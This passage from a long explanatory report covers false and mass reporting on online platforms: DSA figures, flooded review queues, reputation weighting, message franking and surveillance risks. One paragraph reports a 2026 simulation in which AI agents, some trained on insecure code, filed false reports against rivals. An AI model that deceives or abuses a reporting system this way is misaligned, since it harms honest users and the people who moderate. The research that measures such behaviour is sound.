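This suggests that most of these people report in good faith. But reports made in good faith can still be wrong, as the religious volunteers in Pakistan showed, and people with similar politics may make similar mistakes about the same opponents. The survey also probably missed the people who matter most here, because somebody who files false reports for money or revenge is unlikely to answer a voluntary survey. Only 5% to 11% of those invited each month took part. Opponents of REspect! attacked the survey, and Quint et al. had to discard 156 fake responses. They don't rule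 out that some genuine respondents were reporting strategically.

Reporting through an outside organisation also takes more effort than pressing a platform's report button. Quint et al. cite earlier research in which 34% of Germans had reported something to a platform but only about 5% had used an outside organisation. The survey therefore covers a committed minority of reporters.

### What the EU's official figures show

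The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many people they suspend for repeatedly sending manifestly unfounded notices. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 67 such suspensions for January to June 2025. In the same period, Google received about 1.69 million legal notices from the EU about Maps, Play, Shopping, YouTube and advertisements, or about 25,000 notices for every suspension.

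The share of false notices may be higher than one in 25,000, because Google suspends only repeat offenders. A hundred people who each filed one false notice would not be counted. The figure also covers only legal notices, whereas most complaints in a campaign like the one on Weibo accuse people of breaking the platform's own rules. According to the European Commission, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms.

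During the same six months, Google suspended 40,355 Shopping users for repeatedly filing unfounded appeals, so it doesn't seem reluctant to suspend people in general. Either few people persistently send false legal notices, or Google has trouble recognising those who do.

Google's figures for Maps make the second explanation plausible. The company received 930,825 notices alleging defamation on Maps, many of them presumably from businesses that disliked a review. It took 919,363 actions on Maps because it considered the content illegal. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures don't give an acceptance rate, but they suggest that complainants often got what they wanted. Software processed about 617,000 of the Maps notices without human involvement.

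The European Commission counted 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Meta (2025) reports that Facebook users filed 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025, and that the company restored 786,034 items. People whose accounts Facebook had closed filed 3.8 million complaints and got 861,537 accounts back.

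False reports could have caused some of these mistakes, but so could faulty detectors and careless reviewers. Software carried out 97% of Facebook's account closures in the EU, so detectors may well have made most of the errors. Meta sorts its reversals by the rule the user supposedly broke, not by whether a report prompted the decision.

Meta's figures for content removed on legal grounds, such as copyright, defamation and privacy, come closer to measuring how often false reporting works, because these removals often begin with a complaint. Users appealed 10,141 times and Meta restored 4,133 items, or 41%. That is a high share, but people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and a complaint can be mistaken without being malicious.

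Reporters too can appeal when Facebook decides to leave a post up. They did so 1.94 million times, and Meta then removed the post in about 10% of cases. Many of those removals were probably right, but dishonest reporters can use the same appeals process.

### Why the true rate is unknown

Platforms hold nearly all the relevant data, and what they publish is unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared two official sources for the second half of 2025. Platforms send an entry to a public EU database for each moderation decision, and they also publish totals in their own reports. The two sources should agree on how many actions followed legal notices from ordinary users and organisations:

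| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | none | 388,095 |

Snapchat's two figures differ by a factor of almost 600. If outsiders can't tell how many removals followed a notice, they also can't tell how many followed a false one. The database also contains no link to the post or user concerned, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from judging whether a removal was right.

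Even an organisation that judges such cases has trouble getting the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's independent dispute bodies, reviews platforms' decisions to suspend accounts. In the vast majority of these disputes in the year to March 2026, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed for its review (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

Targets know even less, because platforms normally hide who reported them and how many people did. They have to guess from the timing, from taunts, or from the absence of any other explanation. Some people who broke a rule will blame a campaign, to save face or because they sincerely think the rule didn't apply to them, and this makes false reporting look more common than it is. Some targets of a real campaign will blame a faulty algorithm instead, which makes false reporting look rarer. Nobody knows which happens more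 often.

Some cases don't fit neatly into either group. A hostile crowd can search years of someone's posts, find one that broke a minor rule, and report it. The report is accurate and the platform applies its rule correctly, but the target still loses a post or an account because of a campaign, and will probably describe it as mass reporting.

### What data would settle it

A platform could answer much of the question from its own records by drawing a random sample of reported posts, including those it left up, and noting how many reports each one received, when they arrived and what happened next. Independent reviewers would then judge whether each post broke the rules, without knowing the number of reports or the platform's decision. The success rate of unjustified reports would be the share of posts that broke no rules but were removed anyway, out of all the posts that broke no rules.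 Comparing such posts that received one report with those that received a hundred would give a first idea of whether the number of reports affects removal.

That comparison would still have a weakness, since a post that attracts a hundred reports is probably more provocative than one that attracts a single report, even if neither breaks a rule. An experiment would solve this by hiding the number of reports from the platform's software and moderators for a randomly chosen half of reported posts. If the platform then wrongly removed fewer posts in that half than in the other, the number of reports itself must have been causing wrong removals.

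Prevalence is harder to measure, because a log can show that fifty people reported a post within ten minutes but not why. They may have been following an instruction from a private group or reacting to the same shocking video. To tell which, investigators would need evidence of coordination, such as shared target lists. The Stanford researchers had such evidence for Pakistan.

A simpler improvement would be for platforms to publish how many decisions they reversed, broken down by whether a user report, a legal notice or a detector prompted the original decision. This would put an upper limit on how many of the acknowledged errors false reports could have caused, though it wouldn't separate lies from honest mistakes.

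## What happens when a review queue is flooded?

Counts of reversed decisions miss some of the people hurt by false reports. Reviewers may spend hours correctly rejecting every false report while someone who reported a real threat waits for an answer. Nobody has accused that person of anything, so they have no decision to appeal, and they may never learn why nobody helped them.

### How a backlog grows

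Suppose a service's reviewers can clear 1,000 reports a day, and users send 900 genuine ones. If an attacker adds 300 false reports a day, the total rises to 1,200 and the backlog grows by 200 a day. After ten days the backlog is 2,000 reports, and a new report waits two days if the reviewers handle reports in order.

The delay continues after the attacker stops. The reviewers can clear only 100 more reports a day than honest users send, so they need another 20 days to catch up. Over the 30 days, 27,000 genuine reports arrive and wait one day on average. Each of the attacker's 3,000 false reports therefore added nine days to other users' combined waiting time.

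A service could avoid the backlog by making its reviewers work faster. To get through 1,200 reports a day, they would have to spend a sixth less time on each, and they would probably make more mistakes. The service could also close old reports unread, but then some people would get no help.

Sorting reports by severity protects the people in most danger. Suppose 100 of the 900 genuine reports each day are urgent, such as those about threats of violence, and reviewers always take those first. The table shows how long a genuine report waits if it is filed after ten days of the same attack.

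| | Urgent report | Ordinary report |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 2 days | 2 days |
| Sorting, false reports marked ordinary | same day | 2.2 days |
| Sorting, false reports marked urgent | same day | 3.3 days |
| Sorting, everyone marks everything urgent | 2 days | 2 days |

Sorting reports by urgency moves the delay onto people with less serious problems without shortening the backlog, and an attacker who marks every false report urgent makes those people wait even longer. To delay the urgent reports too, this attacker would have to send more than 900 false ones a day. But honest users can cause the same delay even if the attacker sends no more reports than before. If they learn that the service answers only urgent reports quickly, they have a reason to call everything urgent, and then real threats wait two days again.

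### Misuse of a harassment form

*Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence on how people describe urgency. In November 2014, Twitter let Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!), a non-profit group, collect harassment reports from the public and pass on the serious ones for special attention. The paper analyses the three weeks of reports that followed.

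The form asked people whether they feared for their safety. Of the 317 reports that WAM! considered genuine, 18% claimed a safety risk. The reviewers saw no risk in 30 of those, about half. Matias and colleagues suggest that a few people ticked the box to stress how serious their case was, although the reviewers never asked them why they were afraid. In another 54 cases, the reviewers found a risk that the reporter had not claimed. Sorting the queue by the reporters' own answers would therefore have placed more people too low than too high.

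Other people used the form with no interest in getting help. Some filed false complaints to silence or intimidate an account. "Report trolls" posed as victims they had invented, sometimes giving a working email address to prolong the conversation. "Spewers" sent insults and threats to the reviewers.

Reviewers judged 277 of 594 reports, or 47%, to be fake. Nearly 250 of these came from a bot on a single day, when WAM!'s spam filter had a gap. Excluding that day, the share would have been below 10%. Three days earlier, an anonymous message had warned WAM! that GamerGate, a movement linked to harassment in video gaming, planned to send 10,000 false reports. Nobody established who ran the bot. The reviewers had no formal test for a fake and probably rejected a few honest reports.

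The flood doesn't seem to have delayed help much. WAM! sent a personal reply within 24 hours to every report it answered. The bot's reports were largely duplicates, which reviewers can dismiss quickly.

The reviewers' distress did more visible damage. They reported anxiety, sleeplessness and depression, and one stepped down. In the confusion, the team lost track of seven cases in which it had promised an answer within a day. It passed five of them on to Twitter but never told the people concerned. Genuine evidence of abuse can cause this distress as easily as malicious reports can, so the attackers were not necessarily to blame.

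### Attacks on volunteer moderators

Volunteers do much of the reviewing on some platforms. On Reddit, the volunteers who moderate individual communities made about half of the site's 167 million removals from January to June 2023. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) examines 115 discussions in which such moderators asked each other for help.

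The moderators described attackers who filled a community's review queue by falsely reporting many discussions at once. One user sent the same abusive message to a team's shared inbox 30 times within a minute. Reddit limits how fast anyone can file reports, including moderators reporting the attackers, so moderators have to divide that work among themselves. One moderator was afraid to report abuse of the report button because a colleague had been banned after doing so. Moderators bring their hardest problems to these forums, so their discussions show what attackers can do but not how common these attacks are.

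Volunteer moderators can also quit. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists the volume of content, exposure to offensive material and hostility from users among the causes of burnout, and notes that some moderators close a community rather than hand it to someone else. An attacker may therefore be able to shut down a community by exhausting only a few people.

Some attackers post illegal material, which moderators can't leave waiting in a queue. In the summer of 2023, someone did this to Lemmy, a network of discussion sites on independent servers, many of them run by volunteers. According to Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse*, new accounts on the largest server, lemmy.world, posted images of child sexual abuse in several communities. The administrators began vetting new members. The next day, the images came from accounts on other servers, which the vetting didn't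 cover, and the administrators closed the most affected community. They told users that even ten moderators could not have stopped the attack.

The harm spread because when a user on one Lemmy server followed a community on another, the first server stored copies of that community's images. Many volunteers who had nothing to do with lemmy.world therefore ended up with illegal images on their servers. Lemmy made it hard to delete particular images, so some administrators deleted every image that had come from another server. One administrator wrote a program that automatically found and deleted suspected abuse images, but some countries, including the United States, require administrators to report such material, and American law also requires them to preserve it. Several administrators decided that running a server was no longer worth the risk.

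Nobody identified the attackers, and their motive is uncertain. Fediverse Report thought they wanted people to see the images, since many users did. Another possible motive is hostility to the community they hit hardest.

Large platforms can spare their reviewers some of this exposure by automatically comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. For *Securing Federated Platforms*, Roth and Lai (2024) interviewed developers, moderators and researchers about networks of independent servers, such as Mastodon. They found that moderators on these networks had to examine each image themselves, download it, send it to an American child-protection centre and keep it for 90 days. Moderators may also be very young. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) notes that Discord, Reddit, Twitch and Facebook let users moderate from the age of 13.

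Attackers have also flooded review queues with material that frames their rivals. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* reports that members of hacking and fraud groups uploaded abuse images to rivals' Discord communities to get Discord to shut them down.

### Protesters who flood a tip line

In April 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that deports people, opened a hotline called VOICE for victims of crimes by immigrants who could be deported. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine, encouraged people to call it and report crimes by space aliens. He considered the hotline racist propaganda that exploited victims' grief. ICE said the callers were obstructing and mocking victims, but claimed the calls had not disrupted the service.

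Internal emails obtained by The Verge contradicted that claim. Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017) summarises them in a later update. The day after its launch, the hotline received more than 16,400 calls, placed about 2,100 in a queue and answered 260. Some callers waited 79 minutes. An official estimated that ICE would need 400 more operators if calls continued at that rate. BuzzFeed News reported that six contractors were working the hotline in 2018.

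The next day, operators recorded 0.6% of calls as requests for victim services. If the share was the same among the 16,400 calls, about 100 came from people seeking such help, and only one or two of those were answered. This is a rough guess, since some people will have called repeatedly.

Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, used VOICE to study obfuscation, which means deliberately adding confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. They divide the reports that can disrupt such a system into three classes:

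- **Deceptive reports** are meant to be believed. They include false accusations against a person, plausible fakes that spoil the system's data, and real complaints that exaggerate their urgency.
- **Abnormal reports** contain things the system was never meant to handle, such as political opinions, jokes, threats to the operators and accidental calls.
- **Overloading** uses up capacity through silent calls, recorded music, automated submissions or brigading, in which a group coordinates to overwhelm the system.

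The threat model also covers harm that the reporting system itself makes possible. A hotline can expose someone's immigration status to the authorities, encourage neighbours to spy on each other, or let an abusive partner threaten to call it. The model doesn't calculate review delays.

The researchers then analysed 5,164 VOICE call logs. They used a language model to turn each log into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between two logs as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Spam logs were further from the average genuine log than other genuine logs were. Spam logs covered 34 topics, compared with 13 for genuine logs, but spam calls on the same topic used similar language, which suggests coordination. Logs of more than 150 words were more likely to be spam, perhaps because the callers were trying to waste the operators' time.

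Laufer and Grupen conclude that most of the spam was poorly disguised and that a quick look at the topics would be enough to identify it. However, they sorted spam from genuine calls by hand for part of the analysis, so they would have counted any fake that fooled them as genuine. They also warned in 2022 that language models could produce large numbers of convincing reports, and today's models are far better at it.

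Recognising a hoax helps less on the telephone than on a web form, because an operator has already answered the call. Utah's state auditor benefited from this difference in May 2024. A new state law restricted which bathrooms and changing rooms transgender people could use in public buildings, and required the auditor to take complaints about government bodies that broke it. The Utah Office of the State Auditor reported in *State Auditor Releases Sample of Frivolous HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024) that it received more than 10,000 frivolous complaints in almost two weeks. Staff deleted most of them at the first screening, and the form stayed online.

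After three weeks, Utah's auditor had received more than 12,000 bathroom complaints and picked out five that might be sincere, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Of 12K hoax trans bathroom complaints, Utah auditor investigates 5*. None of the five clearly alleged a violation, but his office agreed to review them. Staff could evidently still find some potentially sincere complaints among the hoaxes, though nobody can tell whether they deleted a sincere one by mistake.

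### Are these protests different?

The protesters used the same method as other people who flood queues. Believing in a cause doesn't set them apart, because the Pakistani volunteers who reported supposed blasphemers were sincere too. Nearly all reporting systems call themselves protective, including VOICE and the Utah form, so that label doesn't help distinguish the cases either.

The consequences of a successful report matter more. A harassment report on Twitter can stop someone from threatening the person who sent it. A complaint under the Utah law could bring official attention to a transgender person who had harmed nobody. The protesters wanted to shield people from such complaints, according to a KSL NewsRadio photo caption. Their case is stronger if the law is unjust, but that is a political question that analyzing the queue can't answer. One weakness in their case is that the auditor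 had no power to investigate individuals, as he repeatedly told people on both sides.

The harm from flooding a queue also depends on who else is waiting in it. The Utah form offered complainants an investigation but no emergency help, whereas VOICE did offer help. ICE's *Quarterly Report* (2018) says that the office, in its first five months, referred 127 victims to specialists who could find them social services. One caller, whose former husband had abused her, wanted to know whether he had really been deported. ICE chose the examples and had an interest in defending the hotline, but McCoy's claim that it offered victims no support was too strong. Opponents of the hotline can still accept that blocking it hurt some people who had no part in the dispute.

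Staff can quickly delete obvious jokes from a web form, which limits this harm but also means the jokes do little to hide real complaints. Convincing hoaxes would hide real complaints better and do more damage. The auditor told Utah News Dispatch that a few hundred of the early complaints looked more plausible until the facts didn't match. If staff had believed a hoax about a real school, it could have started an investigation there and drawn attention to the transgender students the protesters wanted to protect.

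## Can reporting be made harder to abuse?

Utah's staff could spot joke reports at a glance and delete thousands of them, but a plausible false report takes a reviewer as long to judge as a true one. A service can defend against such reports by giving less weight to some people's reports, asking for proof that a reported message was sent, limiting who may complain, or changing what happens after a complaint. Most of these measures also burden some honest people.

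### How much do extra reports prove?

Suppose 1% of the posts on a service break its rules, and people are ten times as likely to report a post that breaks them as one that doesn't. Before anyone reports a post, the odds that it breaks the rules are 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each report multiplies those odds by 10, as long as the reporters judged the post independently.

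| Independent reports | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

Now suppose that three friends of Ana's former manager report her video because he asked them to. After the first report, the other two add no information, because they would have arrived whatever the video showed. The three count as one report, and the probability that the video breaks a rule is about 9%. A service that treats them as independent will estimate 91%. Even 9% is too high, because the manager would have wanted the video reported whether or not it broke a rule.

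The service therefore has to work out which reports belong together. Accounts that keep reporting the same targets within minutes of each other are probably coordinating, but honest people coordinate too. Zhang and colleagues interviewed one person whose friend had asked a whole group chat to report something that upset her, and another who said he might flag a post without checking it if someone asked him to. A service can reasonably count such reports as one. But if fifty strangers see a threat in a live stream and all report it within a minute, the timing also looks coordinated, and counting their reports as one would discard good evidence. A service can reduce this risk by letting a burst of reports speed up the review but not influence the verdict.

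### Weighting reporters by their record

Some reporters deserve more weight than others. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) shows how a service could estimate each rater's reliability without knowing beforehand which posts are abusive or which raters are honest. In the paper's model, people rate each item good or bad, and each rater is right with some unknown probability.

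The algorithm starts with a table of all the votes and looks for the division of the items into two groups that best explains how the raters agree and disagree. Mathematically, it multiplies the table by its own transpose, finds the leading eigenvector of the result, and sorts the items by whether their entries are positive or negative. This doesn't reveal which group is the abusive one. To settle that, the service needs to know just one person who is right more than half the time, and it picks the labelling that agrees better with that person's votes. It then estimates everyone's ψ as the share of items on which their votes match the labels. When a new item arrives, it adds up the votes, giving each person the weight

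w = ½ × ln(ψ ÷ (1 − ψ))

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.20, so the first person outweighs five of the second. Someone who votes at random gets zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −1.10, so the algorithm reverses their votes. A saboteur who always votes wrongly is therefore useful to the service, and would do more harm by voting at random. The weights follow the same logic as the table above, because adding logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

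Ghosh and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the damage colluding raters could do. If 1,000 honest raters are right 90% of the time, the formula implies that ten colluders can add at most about 9 percentage points to the share of mislabelled items. With 100 colluders the limit rises to 94 points, which is too high to be a useful guarantee, although the real damage might be much smaller. The paper also considers attackers who vote honestly until the system trusts them and then all vote wrongly on a single item. The chance of an error on that item stays very small as long as the attackers are a small share of the raters.

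A report button makes that condition hard to meet because it records only complaints. A thousand people may watch Ana's video and see nothing wrong with it, but they leave no votes, so her manager's twenty friends could be the only people who rate it. A service could correct for this by asking a few randomly chosen viewers whether the video breaks a rule.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) used AI agents in place of people to test what a service should do with reporters who turn out to be wrong. The agents competed at marketing products on social media, running chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake, and they could report each other for breaking rules. Half of them were bad actors. Some of these were told to win at all costs, or even to misuse reports. Others had only been trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, yet they still filed many false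 reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot simulations. When every report in those two simulations led to removal, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

One remedy is to have a checker examine each report and to remove the reporter if the report is invalid. This worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system. But against the badly trained agents in the chatbot simulation, it did worse than removing agents at random, because both honest agents and the checker sometimes made mistakes.

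The most consistent method never removed anyone for a false report. It gave each agent a reputation instead:

reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker upheld, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how much more a rejected report counts than an upheld one. Each report adds the reporting agent's reputation to a running total against the target, and the checker looks at the case only when the total reaches two thirds. A newcomer's reputation starts at two thirds, so one report from a newcomer triggers a check. If k is 3, a newcomer's reputation falls to one third after one rejected report and to one sixth after two. It then takes four reports from agents with that reputation to trigger a check. The method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad actor that Ye and Steinhardt tried.

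The growing penalty stops an attacker from hiding false reports among true ones, but over time it would also punish the most active honest reporters. Someone who files 1,000 reports and is right about 950 of them ends up with a reputation of 0.20, far below a newcomer's. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, which left little time for this to happen. A real service would have to let old mistakes expire.

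Any such record also depends on who decides that a report was wrong. The inspectors at Yahoo Answers usually checked reports within a day, according to *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*. Scoring people by how often they agree with the system's final decision is cheaper, but it gives them a reason to guess that decision.

Something like this seems to have happened on X's Community Notes, where volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Since September 2022, volunteers whose ratings don't match the eventual outcome have risked losing the right to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the programme's main political divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the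 correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

The rule change may not explain the whole shift, because Elon Musk took over the company a few weeks later and the programme was growing. But people who had joined before the change shifted more than newcomers did, as one would expect if the rule had changed their behaviour. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by how consistent their ratings are after accounting for their general viewpoint, so that consistent dissenters keep some influence. Rating notes is different from reporting abuse, but under a similar rule, users whose reports moderators often misunderstand would face the same pressure to conform or give up.

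### Proving that a message was sent

A user with a perfect reporting record can still forge a screenshot of an encrypted chat, and the company can't check it against the original. The abstract of a Facebook talk in a University of Oxford seminar series describes the danger as Bob forging a report to incriminate Alice. Facebook addressed forged reports in its encrypted Messenger chats with a technique called message franking, named after the marks a post office puts on letters.

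Franking relies on a function called HMAC, which turns a text and a secret key into a short code. In practice, nobody can produce the right code without the key or find a second text that fits the same code. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. Alice's phone generates a random key, puts it inside her message, and computes a code from the two. It then encrypts the message with the key inside.
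2. The phone sends the encrypted message and the code to Facebook, which can't work out the text from the code.
3. Facebook uses a secret key of its own to compute a second code from Alice's code, the sender, the recipient and the time. It forwards both codes and the encrypted message to Bob.
4. Bob's phone decrypts the message, finds Alice's key and recomputes her code. If the result doesn't match, the phone discards the message without showing it. Otherwise Alice could send abuse that Bob would be unable to report.
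5. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends Facebook the text, Alice's key, Facebook's code and the details of who sent the message and when. Facebook recomputes both codes, and they won't match if Bob has changed a single word.

Only Facebook can perform the final check, so Bob can't use the codes to prove to a newspaper or to Alice's employer what she wrote. Alice can no longer deny her words to the company's moderators, though, as *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out. Franking can also protect the person who reports. For example, someone who receives an illegal image can prove that they received it and didn't send it. But some encrypted services don't offer franking.

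The design is easy to get wrong. Facebook used a faster encryption method for images and videos, and *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious sender could exploit it to send an offensive image that the recipient could see but couldn't report. Facebook had worried about forged reports, which would have hurt the accused, but this flaw would have hurt victims. Namavari and Ristenpart write that newer protocols provide strong assurance against such attacks.

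Franking stops a reporter from inventing a message, but it can't show that a real message broke a rule. Suppose Ana jokes to a friend that she could strangle her manager, and the two later fall out. The friend can report the joke as a death threat and prove that Ana wrote it. Strangers can't do the same, because only people who received the message hold the key needed to report it. If twenty of the manager's friends wanted to report Ana, they would first have to get into the chat.

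A reporter can also mislead moderators by leaving messages out. Namavari and Ristenpart give an example in which Bob seems to mock Alice's loss if she omits the message he was answering. In their protocol, the platform keeps two counters for each person, one for messages sent and one for messages received, so it has to store only four numbers for a two-person chat. It stamps the current values on every message, which lets moderators see the true order of the reported messages and how many are missing between them. Moderators can't read the missing messages, and the reporter may have had a good reason to keep them private. But people can also report messages they sent themselves, with the same proof, so either person can supply the missing messages.

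### Counting complaints in private

Some researchers have looked for ways to act on complaints without showing every reported message to a moderator. One proposal, the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System (FACTS), targets fake news on encrypted services. The system keeps a private count of complaints about a message, and a moderator sees the message only after enough users have complained. The idea is that fake news does harm by spreading widely, so a harmful story will reach many people who might report it.

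Requiring a minimum number of complaints before a moderator can see a private message stops a lone false reporter, but a large enough group could still expose the message by filing false complaints. A fixed threshold is also harder on popular messages. If the threshold is 100 complaints and 1% of readers object to almost anything, almost any message with 10,000 readers will reach it. The method doesn't help people who are abused in private, because a threat that a man sends only to his former wife will never draw 100 complaints.

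*Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that needs no moderator, designed for people who write to strangers and want to be taken seriously, such as recruiters and journalists. A sender gets a digital tag from a central server and attaches it to a conversation. The tag shows the recipient a rough version of the sender's reputation score. If the recipient finds the messages inappropriate, they can report the sender by returning the tag to the server, without having an account or revealing the messages' contents. At the end of each period, the server lowers the scores of senders with too many reports, while other scores gradually recover. The server adds random noise to the number of reports so that senders can't easily tell whether a particular person reported them.

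Each tag works only once, which limits the damage a hostile group can do. If a journalist sends 200 tagged messages and 30 of them go to members of the group, the group can file at most 30 reports, even if it has a thousand supporters who never received a tag. On most social networks, by contrast, anyone who can see a post can report it.

But Durak and colleagues concede that a group can report every tag it receives, and that no reputation system can prevent this because false reports are "indistinguishable from valid reports". Sandi lets each recipient decide what counts as inappropriate, so there isn't even a common rule for judging a report false. Durak and colleagues advise senders worried about this to be more careful about which conversations they tag. That advice is reasonable for a recruiter, but a journalist investigating a company has to write to people who may want to hurt her.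 Sandi also assumes that people can't open a new account when their score falls, and enforcing this may require some form of identity check.

### What the rules can do

Software can't reliably recognise a lie, so much depends on what happens after a complaint. Articles 20 to 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act regulate this, but most small companies are exempt.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend the processing of notices and appeals from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must consider how many unfounded filings a person has made, what share of the person's total these were, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. Considering the share protects a diligent reporter who makes ten mistakes in a thousand notices.

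The rule works against crude, persistent abuse by one person, but not against a large group whose members each send one false notice, or against a careful forgery. Under the Act's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can tell it is unfounded without any substantive analysis, so a complaint backed by a cloned account, like those in Vietnam, would not qualify. The duty doesn't cover ordinary reports that someone has broken a platform's own rules, although a platform may apply similar measures to them.

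Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets the conditions for trusted flaggers, whose notices get priority. These organisations must have expertise, be independent of the platforms, and work accurately and objectively. Each year they must publish how many notices they sent and what the platforms did about them. If a flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the national regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the flagger's status. Victims can use a trusted flagger to bypass a flooded queue, but only if a suitable organisation exists and has time for the case. The title of a 2026 study of these organisations, *There is literally zero funding*, suggests that many victims will have to wait.

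Appeals under Articles 20 and 21 are affordable but can be slow. Article 20 requires platforms to decide them in a timely manner but sets no deadline. Under Article 21, an independent dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

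The Act requires human involvement only at the appeal, but a service could require human review before any heavy penalty. In the earlier example of a flooded queue, a single reviewer made 760 correct removals and 210 wrong ones. If a second reviewer who makes mistakes at the same rate had to confirm each removal, wrong removals would fall to about 10 and correct ones to 722. The second reviewer would have to check only those 970 cases.

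These figures assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. But a clone that fools one reviewer may well fool the next, so the second reviewer would need different information, such as the age of both accounts or a reply from the accused. Under the Act, Ana gets reasons only after the platform has acted. It would be fairer for the platform to tell her the accusation and ask for her reply before closing her account, unless someone is in danger.

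A service could also decide in advance what happens to disputed material during an appeal. It makes sense to keep a possible threat or a private sexual image hidden, because every hour online may harm someone. In a copyright or impersonation dispute, a long-established account could usually stay up, since a wrongful closure would hurt its owner more than a short delay would hurt the complainant. Extortionists would then have less power to threaten owners with closure through false reports.

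### Do these defences silence real victims?

Penalties and extra steps for reporters may drive away the people who need help most. Many victims already hesitate to report. Hakami and colleagues cite research in which Black women in the United States often didn't report harassment because they expected no benefit from reporting, and South Asian women held back because platforms didn't understand the regional context. Teenage girls and young women who faced sextortion (usually threats to publish sexual images) hesitated because they were ashamed and doubted a report would work.

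Zhang and colleagues' interviewees also found that flagging took too much effort, and several said they flagged less after platforms ignored them. One received insults in private messages from a person whose post she had criticised and flagged. None of this research measures how many more victims would stay silent if they risked a penalty. Still, a frightened person who is unsure whether a message breaks the rules has good reason not to risk her account, so the objection is very strong when applied to punishing people merely because a service rejected their reports.

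Safeguards against false reports are less likely to discourage genuine ones if reporters never notice them. Message franking, which lets a service verify that a reported message was really sent, happens automatically on the phone, and a second review before an account closure requires no effort from the reporter. A service can keep its report form short and still be slow to impose severe penalties.

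Weighting reporters by their record lies in between. It doesn't threaten anyone with a ban, but it can make a victim's reports useless without her knowing. Suppose a stalker sends a woman messages that look harmless to a stranger, and a moderator rejects her first five reports. Under the reputation formula that did best in the simulations, with k at 3, her score would fall to 0.04, and it would take sixteen reports like hers before anyone checked again. Under a gentler formula the same researchers tested, in which every rejected report counts once, it would take three reports.

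A service can avoid the worst of this by lowering a reporter's weight only when a careful human review finds the report plainly false, not when the reviewer is merely unconvinced. It can also have a person review every report of a threat to someone's safety, whatever the reporter's record, and use the record only to prioritize the other reports. Attackers would then label their reports as threats, and reviewers would have to read those too, but delaying a report of a real threat can do far more harm than taking up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

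Potential victims disagree about whether platforms should give some users' flags more weight than others. Most of the 25 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues belonged to marginalised groups. Some participants thought platforms should give lower priority to people who had misused flags before, while others wanted every user to count equally. Several suggested giving more priority to flags from celebrities and political leaders, which would help people who already find it easy to get a platform's attention.

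Charging a refundable fee for reports is harder to defend. It would deter a bored teenager but do little to deter a client who pays thousands of dollars to remove a news channel, and the woman with the stalker would have lost the fee five times.

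## How does data collected for safety become surveillance?

To judge reporters by their record, a service has to store who reported whom and what a reviewer decided. It may also ask for proof of identity so that people with bad records can't start over with new accounts. These defences protect users from false reports, but somebody can later use the data for another purpose.

Function creep tends to follow the same sequence. A real danger gives an organisation good reason to collect data. The organisation keeps the data because the danger may return and deleting records takes work. Then someone with power over the organisation, or with a legal claim on it, asks for the data. By then the original purpose no longer limits how the data is used, often because the organisation had only promised to keep to it.

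The phone number Ana gave when she reported a threat could reach outsiders as well as the service's own sales department. Suppose her old employer sues to find out who leaked its pay records, and a court orders the service to hand over what it knows about several anonymous accounts, including hers. The employer could then get her number without anyone lying to the service or breaking into it. The service was telling the truth when it said her number was for her safety, but that promise doesn't bind the court.

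### Phone numbers given for security

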